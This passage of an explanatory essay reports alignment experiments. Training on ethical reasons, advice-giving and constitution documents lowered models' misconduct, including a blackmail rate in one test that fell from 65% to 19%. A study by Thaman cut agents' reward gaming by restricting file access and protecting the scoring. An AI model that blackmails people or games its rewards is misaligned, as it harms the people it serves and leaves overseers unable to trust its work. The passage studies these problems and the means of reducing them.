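The model declined to misbehave in all the examples, so good behavior in them can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The responses with reasons discussed the model's ethics and values, while many of the others ignored the chance to misbehave. But the researchers got the responses with reasons by giving the model extra instructions about matters such as honesty and deference to people. Those responses may also have been better in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

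In another set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical problem and the model gave advice. These were much less like the test, but they achieved the same improvement as the largest set in the table with one twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose to 19%. A model that had only memorised how to behave in the test situations would have gained little from advising someone else, so the training seems to have taught something more general.

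Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped, reducing the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. Models with better recall of the constitution tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it.

But these are reasons for behaving well, not the purpose of a particular task. A model may understand why blackmail is wrong without knowing why someone wants a filter cleaned on Mondays. Good values could make a model more willing to serve a purpose it has inferred, so this training mainly affects whether the model cares about that purpose. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged it.

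Making gaming harder can reduce it without changing the model's goals. Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the scoring system and checked the intermediate steps. Gaming fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, with no significant loss of successful work. The workshop's manager could similarly check the filter instead of the tick on the calendar.
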